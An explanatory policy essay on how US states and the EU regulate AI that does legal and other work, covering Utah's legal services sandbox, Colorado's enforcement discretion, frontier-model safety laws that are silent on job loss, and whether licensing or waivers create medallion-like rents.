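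Every American state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers, but it is unclear whether software that drafts a letter or explains a lease is practising law. A pending lawsuit accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, according to EDRM's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* (2026). The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Rethinking Unauthorized Practice of Law in the Age of AI* observes that a warning letter can be enough to make a developer leave a market. Such a threat slows AI without setting conditions that a company could meet. A speaker at a discussion published by Thomson Reuters argued that AI cannot break these rules because it is not a legal person, which may give developers a defence. Illinois avoided that problem in therapy by applying its ban to the company that offers the service.

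Several states are relaxing the rules, in different ways. Utah's Supreme Court opened a supervised programme in 2020 that lets companies with non-lawyer owners, and people who are not lawyers, provide legal services. Nathanael Player, who runs the state courts' self-help centre, told the same discussion that the test was whether a service is better than the "absolute nothing" most people have now. By January 2024 the programme had received 14 complaints across more than 76,000 services, according to IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation*. Nine of them, or about one for every 8,400 services, involved a defined harm to consumers.

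The programme has not replaced many lawyers. IAALS, a legal research institute, found that the share of delivery models involving lawyers rose from 72% to 79%, and that high entry costs may limit the programme's reach. Use of AI was also modest, according to LawNext's *Five Years After Reform, Stanford Study Offers Comprehensive Look at Legal Innovation* (2025). Lifting a licensing rule does not by itself lead to automation, at least while the software is weak. Models are much better now than during most of the period these studies cover, so the same permission could have a larger effect today.

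Colorado uses a lighter method. In September 2025 the office that disciplines its lawyers gave low priority to prosecuting developers of legal help tools, under a policy with an expiry date. A committee paper from Utah Courts (2026) classes this as enforcement discretion, not authorisation, so developers have no permit that the state could suspend. Utah may loosen its own rules further. According to the Utah Supreme Court's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), the justices seemed interested in exempting some AI tools from the rules on practising law and open to requiring disclaimers. If any tool with a disclaimer could operate, people without a lawyer would get help sooner, but the court would give up control over how many tools enter the market and how fast.

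### Work that needs no licence

Writing software, answering customer complaints and translating manuals generally require no state licence, though some related work, such as certified court interpreting, does. When AI takes over part of this work, it usually does so within an existing firm, so there is no new operator whose launch a government could delay.

Suppose a company has 100 customer service workers who each handle 50 enquiries a day, or 5,000 in total. It buys software that resolves 40% of them:

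workers needed = enquiries × share left to people ÷ enquiries per worker = 5,000 × 0.6 ÷ 50 = 60

The company may dismiss 40 of its 100 workers, or stop hiring and wait for 40 to leave. Neither change would be visible from the street. If faster answers led customers to send about 8,300 enquiries a day, the company would still need all 100 workers. The number of jobs lost to the same software therefore depends on the employer and its customers.

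A state could try to require permission for each such use, but it would have to examine thousands of ordinary purchases. Utah's office already had about 40 new pilot proposals when it asked the medical board to help evaluate them, according to the state's *Healthcare AI*. A firm that disliked the conditions could also move its customer service to another state and keep serving the same customers, whereas a robotaxi company has to operate its cars where its riders are.

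### What rules on AI models require

The main laws on AI models currently do little to fill this gap. They apply to a developer wherever its customers are, but while they cover safety extensively, they contain almost nothing about employment.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their main duties to developers of the most powerful models with over $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the reporting deadlines and fines. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The European Union's AI Act instead imposes duties on systems used for listed high-risk purposes, such as recruitment, education and credit. An amendment has postponed those duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

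| Law | Main duties | Duties on job loss |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Register; publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | None |
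| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Manage risks, keep records, ensure human oversight | Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at work |

The American laws are about disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Ten thousand translators losing their income over five years would not meet that definition. The whistleblower clause protects only the developer's own staff who report dangers.

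The AI Act comes closer, because its high-risk list includes software that helps to hire, promote, dismiss or monitor people. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such software, and must assign competent people to oversee it. But translation software does not go on the list just because it replaces translators. Under the act, a firm could therefore have to notify staff before using software to assess their performance, but not before using software to do their jobs. The act lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, so a country could add a duty of its own.

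A stricter model rule would not easily solve the problem. Different customers may use the same model to translate manuals, help nurses write notes or answer complaints. Its developer often doesn't know which customers have cut staff, and a limit on the model would also restrict those that had not. A rule could still require developers to report which occupations' tasks their customers automate. That would help governments direct retraining money, but it would not slow deployment.

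### Whether more licensing would repeat the medallion's faults

Governments could extend professional licensing to more work, such as translation and programming. They could then refuse to license AI for that work, but the rule could also enrich licence holders, as New York's cap enriched medallion owners. A professional licence usually cannot be sold, so it would not leave buyers in debt, but its holders could charge more for as long as the law lasted. Illinois's therapy act, for example, has no end date that would force legislators to reconsider it.

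Supporters of supervised pilots reply that a temporary exception creates no asset. Utah's office states that a participant has "no property right or license". The company cannot transfer the exception without the state's consent, and the state can end it at any time. If a one-year exception earned the same $40,000 of yearly rent as the medallion in the earlier example, it would be worth about $38,000, compared with $800,000 for the medallion.

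This answer is weaker if the end dates are extended. Doctronic's agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the office's current guidance allows two. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a federal bill, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. On the same assumptions, a ten-year waiver would be worth about $309,000, which is enough to justify lobbying for one.

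Pilots also have a narrower reach than their supporters sometimes suggest. Utah's office can offer companies relief only from existing rules that restrict them. A state that wanted to admit translation software in supervised stages would first have to ban it, then enforce the ban against any firm that could offer it online.
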